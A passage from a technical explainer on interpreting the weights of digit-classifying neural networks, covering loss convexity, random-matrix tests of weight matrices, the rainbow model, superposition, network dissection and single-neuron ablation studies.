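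The clear pictures show whole digits rather than strokes, and they belong to output neurons. In a network with a middle layer, harmonic loss would compare the middle neurons' activity with the output weights. It would affect the pixel weights only indirectly, so it might not make their pictures clearer.

### Noisy pictures without a local minimum

The linear classifier also provides a test of 3Blue1Brown's suggestion that the pictures look strange because training got stuck in a poor local minimum. With cross-entropy, a linear classifier has no poor local minima. To see why, move all the weights in a straight line at a constant speed. For any one image, each output yᵢ = wᵢ·x then changes at a constant rate vᵢ. The loss for that image is

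log(Σ exp(yᵢ)) − y for the correct digit,

and its second derivative along the line is

Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)².

This is the variance of the rates vᵢ, weighted by the probabilities pᵢ. A variance is never negative, so the loss along any straight line never curves downwards. The same is true of the total loss over all the images. If there were a better setting than some local minimum, the total loss on the line from the minimum to that setting would start out level or rising and later fall, so it would have to curve downwards somewhere. Every local minimum is therefore as good as the best setting.

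The cross-entropy pictures in Baek and colleagues' experiment were still noisy. Ten passes may not have been enough to reach the lowest possible loss, but there were no poor local minima for training to get stuck in, so a local minimum isn't needed to explain noisy pictures.

Longer training wouldn't necessarily remove the noise either, because many settings of the weights have exactly the same loss. Changing the weights of always-blank pixels doesn't affect the loss. Adding the same picture, even one of pure speckle, to the weights of all ten digits doesn't affect it either, because all ten outputs shift equally and softmax depends only on their differences. Plain gradient descent never removes this shared speckle. For each training image, it adds a multiple of the image to the correct digit's weights and subtracts the same total from the other nine digits' weights, so the sum of the ten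 sets of weights stays exactly as it was before training, however low the loss gets.

A classifier that cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum also has noisy weight pictures, so the noise in 3Blue1Brown's pictures is not evidence that its network is stuck. The network may still be stuck, since networks with middle layers can have poor local minima.

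## Statistical tests: how random the weight matrix is

A picture of the weights that looks like speckle can contain a pattern too faint to see. Statistical tests are more sensitive than the eye because mathematicians know in detail how large random matrices behave. A layer's initial weights behave this way, so if the trained weights behave differently, training must have changed them. But a layer can learn a great deal and still test as random.

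### Singular values and the random range

The tests treat all the neurons in a layer together. Stacking their weight pictures as rows gives a matrix W, which has 16 rows and 784 columns in Sanderson's network. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts,

W = ν₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ν₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where v is a pattern of 784 pixel values, u is a pattern of 16 neuron values, and the singular value ν is the strength of the connection between them. If the input is v₁, the layer's pre-activations (ignoring biases) are ν₁ times u₁. All the patterns have length 1. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

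For a purely random matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, use it as their baseline. If the weights are independent, with an average of zero and a typical size of σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n)),

where n is the longer side of the matrix and m the shorter. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, so in a real one the largest value may fall slightly outside. With PyTorch's default initial weights, σ is about 0.021, and the first layer of a digit network starts out as follows:

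| First-layer neurons | Number of singular values | Random range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.29 to 0.87 |
| 1,024 | 784 | 0.08 to 1.24 |

The singular values for 16 neurons fall in a narrow range because 16 random vectors with 784 entries are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all 16 singular values would be 0.58, the length of one neuron's weight vector.

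Suppose training adds the same pattern to the weights of all 16 neurons, positively in some and negatively in others, with a length of 0.5 in each. The added matrix has one nonzero singular value, 0.5 × √16 = 2. The trained matrix would then have one singular value of about 2.1, far above the random range, and the other 15 would still be within that range.

A much fainter pattern would also show up. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) uses a formula from random matrix theory in which a pattern stands out from the noise once its own singular value exceeds σ√n (m/n)^(1/4). Here the threshold is 0.22, or a length of about 0.055 per neuron, which is less than a tenth of the length of the noise. A pattern that faint would be invisible in a single weight picture. The threshold is only a guide, because the formula assumes that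 the pattern is independent of the noise, whereas in the theory of *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), what training adds to a layer depends on the layer's initial weights.

The singular values of the weight matrix stay the same if one shuffles the pixels or rotates the inputs or the neurons, so they don't show whether the weights are local or whether the neurons are selective. For example, if the weights of sixteen neurons were clean, non-overlapping strokes, each with a norm of 0.58, all sixteen singular values would be 0.58, in the middle of the random range.

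### Tests on trained networks

Thamm and colleagues mainly studied a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, three layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, until it classified every training image correctly, and it then classified about 55% of new images correctly. After training, most of the singular values in its second layer still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, but a few were much larger than any in a random matrix. The modified curve has adjustable limits, so a good fit is weaker evidence of randomness than a match with the original law. Thamm and colleagues therefore used two further tests.

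One test looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the gaps s in a random matrix follow the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

Small gaps are rare under this formula, with fewer than 1% below 0.1, compared with almost 10% for points scattered independently along a line. The researchers compared the measured gaps with the formula and calculated a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large if the formula were correct. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against randomness. The test found no sign of learning in any of the first layers. The p-values were 0.347, 0.993 and 0.768 for three networks trained from different initial weights, and 0.799 for a network with 1,024 first-layer neurons.

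The match with the random-matrix formula is weak evidence that the layers learned little. Thamm and colleagues also trained networks in the lazy regime, where weights barely move, and in the opposite regime, where they move a lot. In both cases, the gaps between neighbouring singular values in the second layer matched the formula. A large random component is enough to make neighbouring values repel each other, whatever else the matrix contains.

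The other test checks whether the entries of each pattern, u or v, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries, as they would in a random matrix. In the second layer, most patterns passed, and those with the largest singular values failed. The same three researchers applied the test to a first layer in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022). In a network with 1,024 first-layer neurons, also trained on CIFAR-10, 14.3% of the patterns deviated from randomness, namely those with singular values above 2.3. That threshold is close to the upper limit of the fitted random range, about 2.

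For a first layer with more inputs than neurons, the researchers test the u patterns, which have one entry per neuron. A failed test means the layer distributes a pattern over its neurons in an unusual way. It doesn't show what the corresponding pixel pattern looks like, or whether a person would recognise it.

Some trained layers look much more random than others, even within one network. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) reports that 73% of the singular values in one layer of a vision transformer, a larger kind of image classifier, fell in the random part, compared with 99.73% in another layer. Researchers also disagree about whether the large singular values follow a power law, as they would in a random matrix with occasional enormous entries. Martin and Mahoney argued in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that they do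 in large modern networks, but Thamm and colleagues tested eight layers and rejected a power law for six.

### Learning that looks random

Thamm and colleagues warn that a layer may have learned something even if its weights match the predictions for a random matrix. For example, a student network can be trained to imitate a teacher network whose weights are random. If both have the same architecture and the student learns perfectly, it ends up with the teacher's weights, which every test would classify as random. They expect the tests to work better for image classification, where a few patterns seem to be enough to capture the rule to be learned.

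Even there, the tests can miss learning. The lazily trained network classified 50.4% of new photographs correctly, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one, yet the singular values of its second layer had hardly changed from their initial distribution. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that added eight percentage points, but no test on the final weights detected it. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones revealed the learning. The difference was partly random, but it also had some large singular values whose patterns were clearly not random.

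In their follow-up, Staats and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, so the networks had to memorise labels that followed no rule. They then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured how many training images the network still assigned to their training labels. In one layer of a convolutional network trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before accuracy dropped sharply. With completely random labels, the drop came after about 30%. The memorised labels depended on singular values in the middle of the spectrum, although the patterns there passed the test for randomness.

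This finding can be used to improve trained networks. When 40% of the labels were wrong, removing about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 percentage points, because it erased some of the memorised errors. Also shrinking the large singular values, which the random part had inflated, brought gains of up to 6%. The method stopped working for networks trained far beyond the point of fitting every image. Staats and colleagues suggest that the learned rule and the memorised labels were by then mixed throughout the spectrum. Training a digit network long after it has stopped making errors could mix them in the same way.

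### Do small singular values matter?

The 2022 experiments suggested that small singular values are dispensable, but the same group later found exceptions in language models. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B and found singular values above and below the range expected for a random matrix. The singular vectors for these values overlapped strongly with the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied, while those for values inside the range hardly did.

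They also divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth always did considerable damage. In some layers of Pythia, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) made little difference, but removing them afterwards severely reduced accuracy. According to the conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

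The proposed explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. In a square random matrix, many singular values start close to zero, so training can't reduce them much. In a rectangular one, all of them start well above zero, and training can mark a pattern by reducing its singular value. A digit network's first layer is usually rectangular. For 16 neurons, a singular value of 0.2 would be as much a departure from the random range as one of 1, so tests of such a layer should check for values that are too small as well as too large. The influential small values in the language models lay outside the random range, so the finding is consistent with the idea that departures from randomness indicate learning. It contradicts only the narrower claim that the large values hold everything important.

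An appendix to the 2024 version has a result that is more relevant to digit networks. The group trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and froze the first two layers of one at their random initial weights. In both networks, they then set singular values that made up 80% of the sum in those two layers to zero:

| First two layers | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
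| Trained | 53.5% | 50% |
| Frozen at random weights | 46% | chance level |

The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had learned to use the random features from the frozen layers, so removing most of those features ruined the network's performance. Damage from removing singular values therefore shows that the network relies on them, but doesn't show that training put information there.

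### Tests on digit networks

Thamm and colleagues mention MNIST as a data set on which their approach works, but all the networks they list were for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Nishikawa and colleagues provide the most direct check of a digit network's first layer. Their network had 784 inputs and layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons, and they trained it with ordinary gradient descent for 30 passes. They estimated the upper limit of the random range in two ways. By one estimate 51 singular values of the first layer exceeded it, and by the other 47. (Their table lists 1,024 singular values for this layer, but a matrix with 784 columns has at most 784.)

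About 6% of the singular values were thus too large to be random, compared with 22% or 25% in the first layer of the corresponding CIFAR-10 network. A smaller share for digits is plausible because centred digits vary in fewer ways than photographs do.

The other 94% of the singular values, which lay inside the random range, still affected accuracy. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed them, test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the number of errors. Some learned patterns may have been too weak to stand out from the noise. The later layers may also have come to rely on the random features, as in the frozen network. Retraining the later layers after the removal would help separate these explanations, because those layers could then adapt to the loss of the random features.

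The number of large singular values also depends on the batch size used in training. Batches of 64 images produced more singular values outside the random range than batches of 256, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.43% and 98.24%. For the same number of passes through the data, batches of 256 allow only a quarter as many training steps, so the weights have less opportunity to move. Counting large singular values is therefore a poor way to compare how well two digit networks have learned.

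Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, ran a different test on a digit network with 200 neurons in each middle layer. They shuffled all the entries of a weight matrix before calculating its singular values. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights but keeps their values, so singular values outside the random range (outliers) can only come from unusual weights, such as a few enormous ones. They trained the network on just 1,000 images for up to ten million steps. Accuracy on new digits rose late in training and eventually fell again. The shuffled first layer had no outliers when the network was most accurate, and nine after its accuracy had collapsed. This suggests that the first layer of the most accurate network had no weights extreme enough for this test to detect, but the test can't show whether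 those weights formed patterns.

### Outliers that are not useful features

Singular values above the random range don't always indicate something useful either. The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that all weights have the same typical size. Digit networks can violate this assumption without learning any pattern, for example if Adam enlarges the weights at rarely inked pixels. Suppose a layer of 1,024 neurons contains only independent noise, but the noise is five times as strong at 39 edge pixels, 5% of the image. At least 39 singular values would then exceed the range calculated from the typical size of all the weights. Shuffling each pixel's weights among the neurons can test for this, because it keeps the differences between pixels but destroys patterns shared across pixels. Outliers that remain after the shuffling are probably due to uneven noise.

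Training can also create real patterns in the weights that don't help the network do its task. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer that learn a rule depending on only a few directions of the input. They split each neuron's weights into a part along those directions and a perpendicular part, which can't contribute to the rule. The perpendicular part still developed large outlying singular values. In one simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, its largest squared singular value was about 63, up from at most 4 at the start.

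This happens because each training step adds a multiple of the whole input, including the irrelevant part, to every neuron's weights, and neurons with similar outgoing weights receive similar multiples. In simulations, networks did better on new data when Demir and Doğan kept the directions of the irrelevant part fixed. Their inputs were Gaussian noise, each used only once, so the size of the effect may be quite different for digits. The mechanism only requires inputs to contain something unrelated to the answer, which might include the slant of a digit.

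### Neurons as random draws

If a trained layer is still largely random, its neurons might be random samples. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) develop this idea into the rainbow model in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. In this model, each first-layer neuron's weights are drawn independently from a probability distribution that training determines, so a particular network's neurons are a random sample from that distribution.

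Two networks can then have no neuron in common and still treat images in nearly the same way. A natural measure of how similar two images x and y are to a layer of d neurons is the average product of their activities:

k(x, y) = (1/d) Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x) ReLU(wᵢ·y).

Each neuron contributes one random term to the average. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches a fixed value as the number of neurons grows, and this value depends only on the distribution. For example, take two perpendicular images of length 1 and neurons whose weights each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The fixed value is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16, and layers of different widths typically miss it by the following amounts:

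| Neurons | Typical deviation from 0.16 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Two layers of 2,000 neurons therefore nearly agree on how similar the images are, while two layers of 16 may disagree badly.

If two layers produce the same similarities for all images, their patterns of activity differ only by a rotation, which the next layer can undo by rotating its own weights. A later layer usually can't undo the rotation of the neurons discussed earlier, because that rotation was applied before the ReLU, whereas this one relates activities that have already passed through it.

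Guth and colleagues trained networks from different initial weights and rotated their activities to match as closely as possible. The remaining differences shrank as the networks became wider. This happened in every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in most layers of a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, though the last few layers of the ImageNet network still differed considerably at the largest width tested. Wide networks therefore seem to learn nearly the same similarities between inputs. That alone doesn't prove that their neurons are independent draws, since other arrangements of neurons could produce the same similarities.

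### What the covariance contains

In the simplest version of the model, the distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so the covariance of the weights, C, describes it completely. For the first layer, C is a 784 by 784 table of how strongly each pair of pixel weights varies together across neurons. We can estimate C as WᵀW/d. The main patterns of this estimate are the right singular vectors v of W, and the variance along each is ν²/d, where ν is the corresponding singular value. A large singular value therefore corresponds to a pixel pattern that is strong across the neurons as a whole.

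Suppose the two main patterns in C are a loop, A, and a bar, B, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. Each neuron's weights would then be

3g₁A + 2g₂B + noise,

where g₁ and g₂ are random numbers drawn afresh for every neuron. One neuron might be 1.5A − 2.4B plus noise, and another −3.6A + 0.2B plus noise. Most of the pictures would be confusing mixtures, although the layer as a whole has learned exactly two recognisable patterns. Guth and colleagues accordingly suggest treating the main patterns of the covariance as the learned features, and the individual neurons as random. If digit networks worked like this, it would explain why their weight pictures are hard to interpret even where training has changed them a lot.

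The Gaussian version was tested on scattering networks. In these convolutional networks, fixed filters called wavelets process neighbouring pixels, and training only adjusts how the network combines the filters' outputs. In one such network of width 128, about 30 patterns in a layer's covariance were enough for nearly full accuracy. In a deeper one, these patterns largely matched the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most, especially in early layers. Those directions can be calculated without labels.

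The researchers also tracked the weights during training and found that, along each main pattern, training mostly multiplied the initial weights by a common factor. A neuron that started with more of a pattern than other neurons also ended with more of it. So the random numbers g₁ and g₂ in the example would be left over from the initial weights, and dividing out the learned covariance nearly recovers them. Initial noise can affect a weight picture both as leftover speckle and as the random proportions in which a neuron mixes the learned patterns.

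### Replacing the neurons

The strongest test of the model is to discard the trained neurons and draw new ones. Guth and colleagues estimated the covariance of every layer in a scattering network with seven middle layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They drew new Gaussian weights for the first layer, rotated the second layer's covariance to match the new activities, drew its weights, and continued in this way to the end. At the largest width, the results were:

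| Network | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| New neurons, original output weights rotated to fit | 85% |
| New neurons, output layer retrained | 89% |

Random mixtures of the same patterns replaced all the original neurons, so most of the accuracy did not depend on those neurons individually. If the trained network had relied on carefully tuned single neurons, replacing them should have reduced accuracy much more. Guth and colleagues note that most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but they also cite one, based on an infinitely wide convolutional network, that reached 90%. High accuracy alone therefore does not prove that the new neurons work because of the learned covariance.

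The gap between the trained and redrawn networks grew as the networks became narrower. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version was inadequate at the usual widths, and Guth and colleagues note that other researchers have found neurons with specialised meanings in networks trained on ImageNet. The fixed wavelets were also essential, because ordinary convolutional filters respond to particular orientations and scales, and a single Gaussian distribution can't produce filters with this variety. The general model allows other distributions, but the covariance doesn't describe them completely.

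A covariance doesn't distinguish neurons that each detect one pattern from neurons that mix several. Suppose A and B are perpendicular patterns of length 1. In one layer, half the neurons have weights A or −A and the other half have B or −B, with both signs equally common. In another layer, every neuron has weights gA + hB, where g and h are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½. Both layers have the same covariance, apart from chance variation in the draws, but every neuron in the first detects a single pattern, while nearly every neuron in the second mixes both. Redrawing the first layer's weights from a normal distribution with the same covariance would produce a layer like the second, and any loss of accuracy would show how much the single-pattern detectors had mattered.

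Guth and colleagues did not run this test on digits. In their own networks, the first layer deviated from a Gaussian more than most later layers did, although they could still replace it with Gaussian draws. A 16-neuron network is particularly poorly suited to the test. The covariance of 784 weights has 307,720 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 16 neurons. Pooling neurons from many trained networks would help, since each weight position corresponds to the same pixel in every network, but 16 new draws could still give a very different set of similarities from the original 16 neurons.

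Liu and colleagues found that untrained layers matched the accuracy of trained ones on MNIST, so in a wide enough network, neurons drawn without any learned covariance might also do as well as trained neurons. A useful test on digits would therefore need a network narrow enough for untrained neurons to do clearly worse. It would compare three versions of the first layer: one trained, one redrawn from the learned covariance, and one purely random, with the later layers retrained each time.

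## Comparing single neurons with other directions

If a layer's neurons were only random samples from a learned distribution, as in the rainbow model, there would be little point in studying any one of them. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared distributed codes with local ones, in which each thing a network represents has its own neuron.

A distributed code has the advantage of generalising automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from the neurons that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same neurons are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own neuron, changing the chimpanzee neuron's connections would not affect predictions about gorillas.

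The opposite extreme is the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The term began around 1969, largely as a joke, but some researchers defend a serious version. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Bowers's definition, in which a neuron codes for one familiar thing and doesn't directly help represent anything else. *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that experiments give enough reason to doubt that brains work this way. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) studied an artificial network for tables of data, looking for neurons tied to a single medical diagnosis. The most selective neuron scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered too low for a grandmother cell.

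A first-layer neuron that detects one short stroke would be a simpler version of a grandmother cell, but a layer can represent strokes precisely without such neurons. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton explains how neurons with broad, overlapping ranges can locate something accurately. If three of them are active at once, the thing must lie where their ranges overlap. For something with k properties, making every range r times as wide cuts the number of neurons needed for the same accuracy by a factor of r^(k−1). A stroke has at least three properties (horizontal position, vertical position and angle), so with ranges three times as wide, a ninth as many neurons would do. The drawback is that two similar strokes in the same image become hard to tell apart. Broad blobs in the weight pictures are therefore compatible with the layer as a whole representing strokes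 precisely.

### Random directions on digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the images that excite it most and looking for something they share. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activities for image x, the two procedures are:

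- for a neuron, pick the images with the largest φ(x)·e, where e is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others;
- for a random direction v, pick the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

Szegedy and colleagues chose images from the MNIST test set, which the network had not seen in training. The images that produced the strongest response in one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another neuron shared a straight diagonal stroke. The images with the strongest response along one random direction shared a round stroke at the top, and those for another direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons, and the same was true for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs. The researchers concluded that the neurons are no better than a random set of directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

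This result supports only limited conclusions about first-layer weights. The paper's abstract makes the claim about "high level units", meaning neurons in the later layers. The text also describes the digit network as convolutional. That may be a slip, because the paper's list of MNIST networks includes only fully connected ones and one built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), and a later passage says there are no results for convolutional MNIST networks yet. In either case, the experiment compared responses to images, not pictures of the weights.

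In the first layer, a direction has a weight picture of its own, provided one combines the pre-activations rather than the ReLU outputs:

v₁(w₁·x) + v₂(w₂·x) + … = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …)·x.

The picture for a direction v is the sum of the neurons' pictures, weighted by the entries of v. If the neurons' weights were independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, any such sum with v of length 1 would have the same distribution as a single neuron's weights. Random directions would then look as good as neurons. The ReLU breaks this equivalence because it acts on each neuron before the next layer combines them.

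### What the top images leave out

Szegedy and colleagues judged the sets of images by eye and did not score how much the images in a set had in common. People are good at finding something in common among ten digits, especially if "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" counts as a single description, as it did for one of the neurons.

The top ten images are also an extreme sample, only 0.1% of the 10,000 test images. A neuron that responds most strongly to looped 2s may respond nearly as strongly to thousands of unrelated digits.

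A more serious problem is that digits come in ten classes, and a trained network separates them. Suppose the average 7 scores one standard deviation higher than the average 9 along some random direction, and the other digits score much lower. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit. If the scores within each digit follow a bell curve, about ten 7s score more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average 7, while on average only 0.4 of the 9s score that high. Nearly all of the ten highest-scoring images would then be 7s, and they would probably look alike because they are all extreme in the same direction. Almost any direction that separates the digits this well would pass the test, whether or not the network uses it.

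Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would have shown how much of the coherence came from learning. Without it, coherent top images are equally weak evidence that random directions are meaningful and that neurons are.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) dealt with two of these problems in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They replaced the human judge with a score, using a separate image network to measure the average similarity among the five images that most excite a direction. They also checked less extreme images. A program compared two other images with a direction's nine top images and guessed that the one more similar to the nine excites the direction more.

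Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer of 256 neurons in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. They grouped images that produced similar activity in the layer and used each group's centre as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons. The program's guesses got worse for both as the images became less extreme, but remained better for the directions. The advantage was largest when similarity meant having the same colours, and smaller when it meant belonging to the same class. Because the directions were chosen to suit the data, the result supports a narrower claim than that of Szegedy and colleagues. Some directions are easier to interpret than neurons, but this doesn't mean that any random direction is as easy to interpret as a neuron.

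### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The usual reply to Szegedy and colleagues is that ReLU makes the neurons a privileged basis. But Elhage and colleagues describe an opposing effect. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which makes features less likely to align with single neurons.

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if the features rarely occur together. Suppose A activates the first neuron, B activates the second, and C activates both. The next layer can then recover all three features with three ReLU neurons, where n₁ and n₂ are the activities of the first two:

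| Image contains | n₁ | n₂ | A: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | B: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | C: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first responds to A and C, which may be unrelated, yet the next layer can tell them apart whenever only one feature is present. When A and B occur together, as in the last row, the network mistakes them for C. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, A and B occur together in only 0.25% of images, so the network gains a third feature with few errors. If each appears in half the images, the combination appears in a quarter of them, which makes the scheme a bad one.

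Elhage and colleagues found this dependence on rarity when they trained small networks to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they represented all five, with the directions arranged like the points of a pentagon.

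There is less reason to expect superposition in a digit classifier than in a model trained on language or photographs, partly because strokes aren't rare. A horizontal stroke near the top can occur in a 5 or a 7, and a loop in a 6, 8, 9 or 0. A layer of 2,000 neurons also has more neurons than the image has pixels. Superposition is more likely in a layer of 16 neurons, but because the features are common, a network that small might not represent some of them at all.

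Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the nine-pixel example, neurons P and Q represented only two features between them, but each responded to both bars. So a polysemantic neuron in a digit network is not evidence that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

### Rotating a layer and counting detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim of Szegedy and colleagues by measurement instead of visual judgement. They assembled a collection of photographs with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

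The activity of a convolutional neuron forms a map over the image. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the places that showed a given concept. The score was the area covered by both regions divided by the area covered by at least one of them. They called a neuron a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area, but they report that other thresholds gave the same qualitative conclusions.

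The original Network Dissection study examined the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. It then rotated the layer's outputs at random, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 neurons. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell further as the rotation increased. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later and longer version of the study, rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both of the networks tested.

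The rotation removed no information, because it came after the ReLU and the next layer could undo it. The original neurons still matched nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of them did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are no better than random directions.

The two studies measured different things, though. The ten images that score highest along a random direction can look alike even if the direction doesn't correspond to any particular object. Bau and colleagues' test is stricter because it covers every image in the collection and measures where in each image the activity occurs.

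The method is less informative about early layers. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels it gave to neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in its first. The collection has few concepts that fit the simple patterns in early layers, and the method gives no credit to a neuron for detecting something without a label. A fully connected neuron produces one number per image rather than a map, so a version for digit networks would need labels for whole images, such as "closed loop" or "crossbar", and a score for how well each neuron predicts them.

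The number of detectors also depends on the training method. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, greatly reduced the number in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets training rotate the representation away from the neurons more easily. An architecture can therefore have a privileged basis and still learn features that don't line up with it.

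### Removing neurons one at a time

A detector helps explain the network only if the network relies on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this reliance by fixing one neuron's activity at zero and measuring how much the error on new images rose. Their networks included a fully connected one for MNIST with two layers of 128 neurons.

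They compared this damage with each neuron's class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the digit that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other digits. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one digit and 0 for a neuron whose average response is the same for all ten.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many highly selective neurons could be removed with almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In all three networks studied, removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that first-layer neurons are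 unimportant.

Class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a neuron detects a stroke. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 1 whenever an image has a certain stroke and 0 otherwise, and that five of the ten digits always have the stroke and the other five never do. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 4/9, which gives an index of only 0.38, even though the neuron detects the stroke perfectly. Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that distinguish several classes, and got similar results. But they note that they didn't measure selectivity for features, so their result may not apply to stroke detectors.

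Some evidence suggests that selectivity for features behaves differently from selectivity for classes. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation harmed convolutional networks more than removing neurons with a weak preference. A preference for an orientation is much closer to what people hoped to see in digit networks than a preference for a whole class.

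Removing neurons one at a time can also make important neurons look unimportant, because if two neurons do the same job, the network can lose either one without harm. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos add that removal can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. They therefore trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks don't need class-selective neurons and that such neurons sometimes harm performance. It also mentions experiments by others in which removing many neurons together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

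Unlike these tests, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares neurons with other directions, by removing either single units or randomly rotated directions from convolutional networks. Removing a unit tended to hurt a few particular classes, while removing a random direction did less class-specific damage. Units mattered only slightly more than random directions for overall accuracy. This fits both earlier findings. Neurons can have more specific roles than random directions, as the dissection test suggests, even if the network as a whole hardly depends on any one of them.

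Accurate digit networks seem to spread their computation across many neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained some MNIST networks on correct labels and others on partly or fully shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. They then removed more and more neurons in random order, and the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images sooner. Those networks were also less robust to random noise added to all the neurons, which disturbs every direction and not just single neurons.

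Dropout protected networks trained on shuffled labels against the removal of neurons, but only until the share removed reached the share switched off in training. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can cope with dropout by making just enough copies of the same information. Hinton and colleagues proposed a different response, in which each neuron learns to be useful alone, to explain the more stroke-like weight pictures of their dropout networks.

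### Narrow and wide layers

Whether single neurons are readable may depend on how many neurons the layer has. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in the width of the last hidden layer, which was fully connected and had 20 neurons in one network and 2,048 in the other. Both networks classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly.

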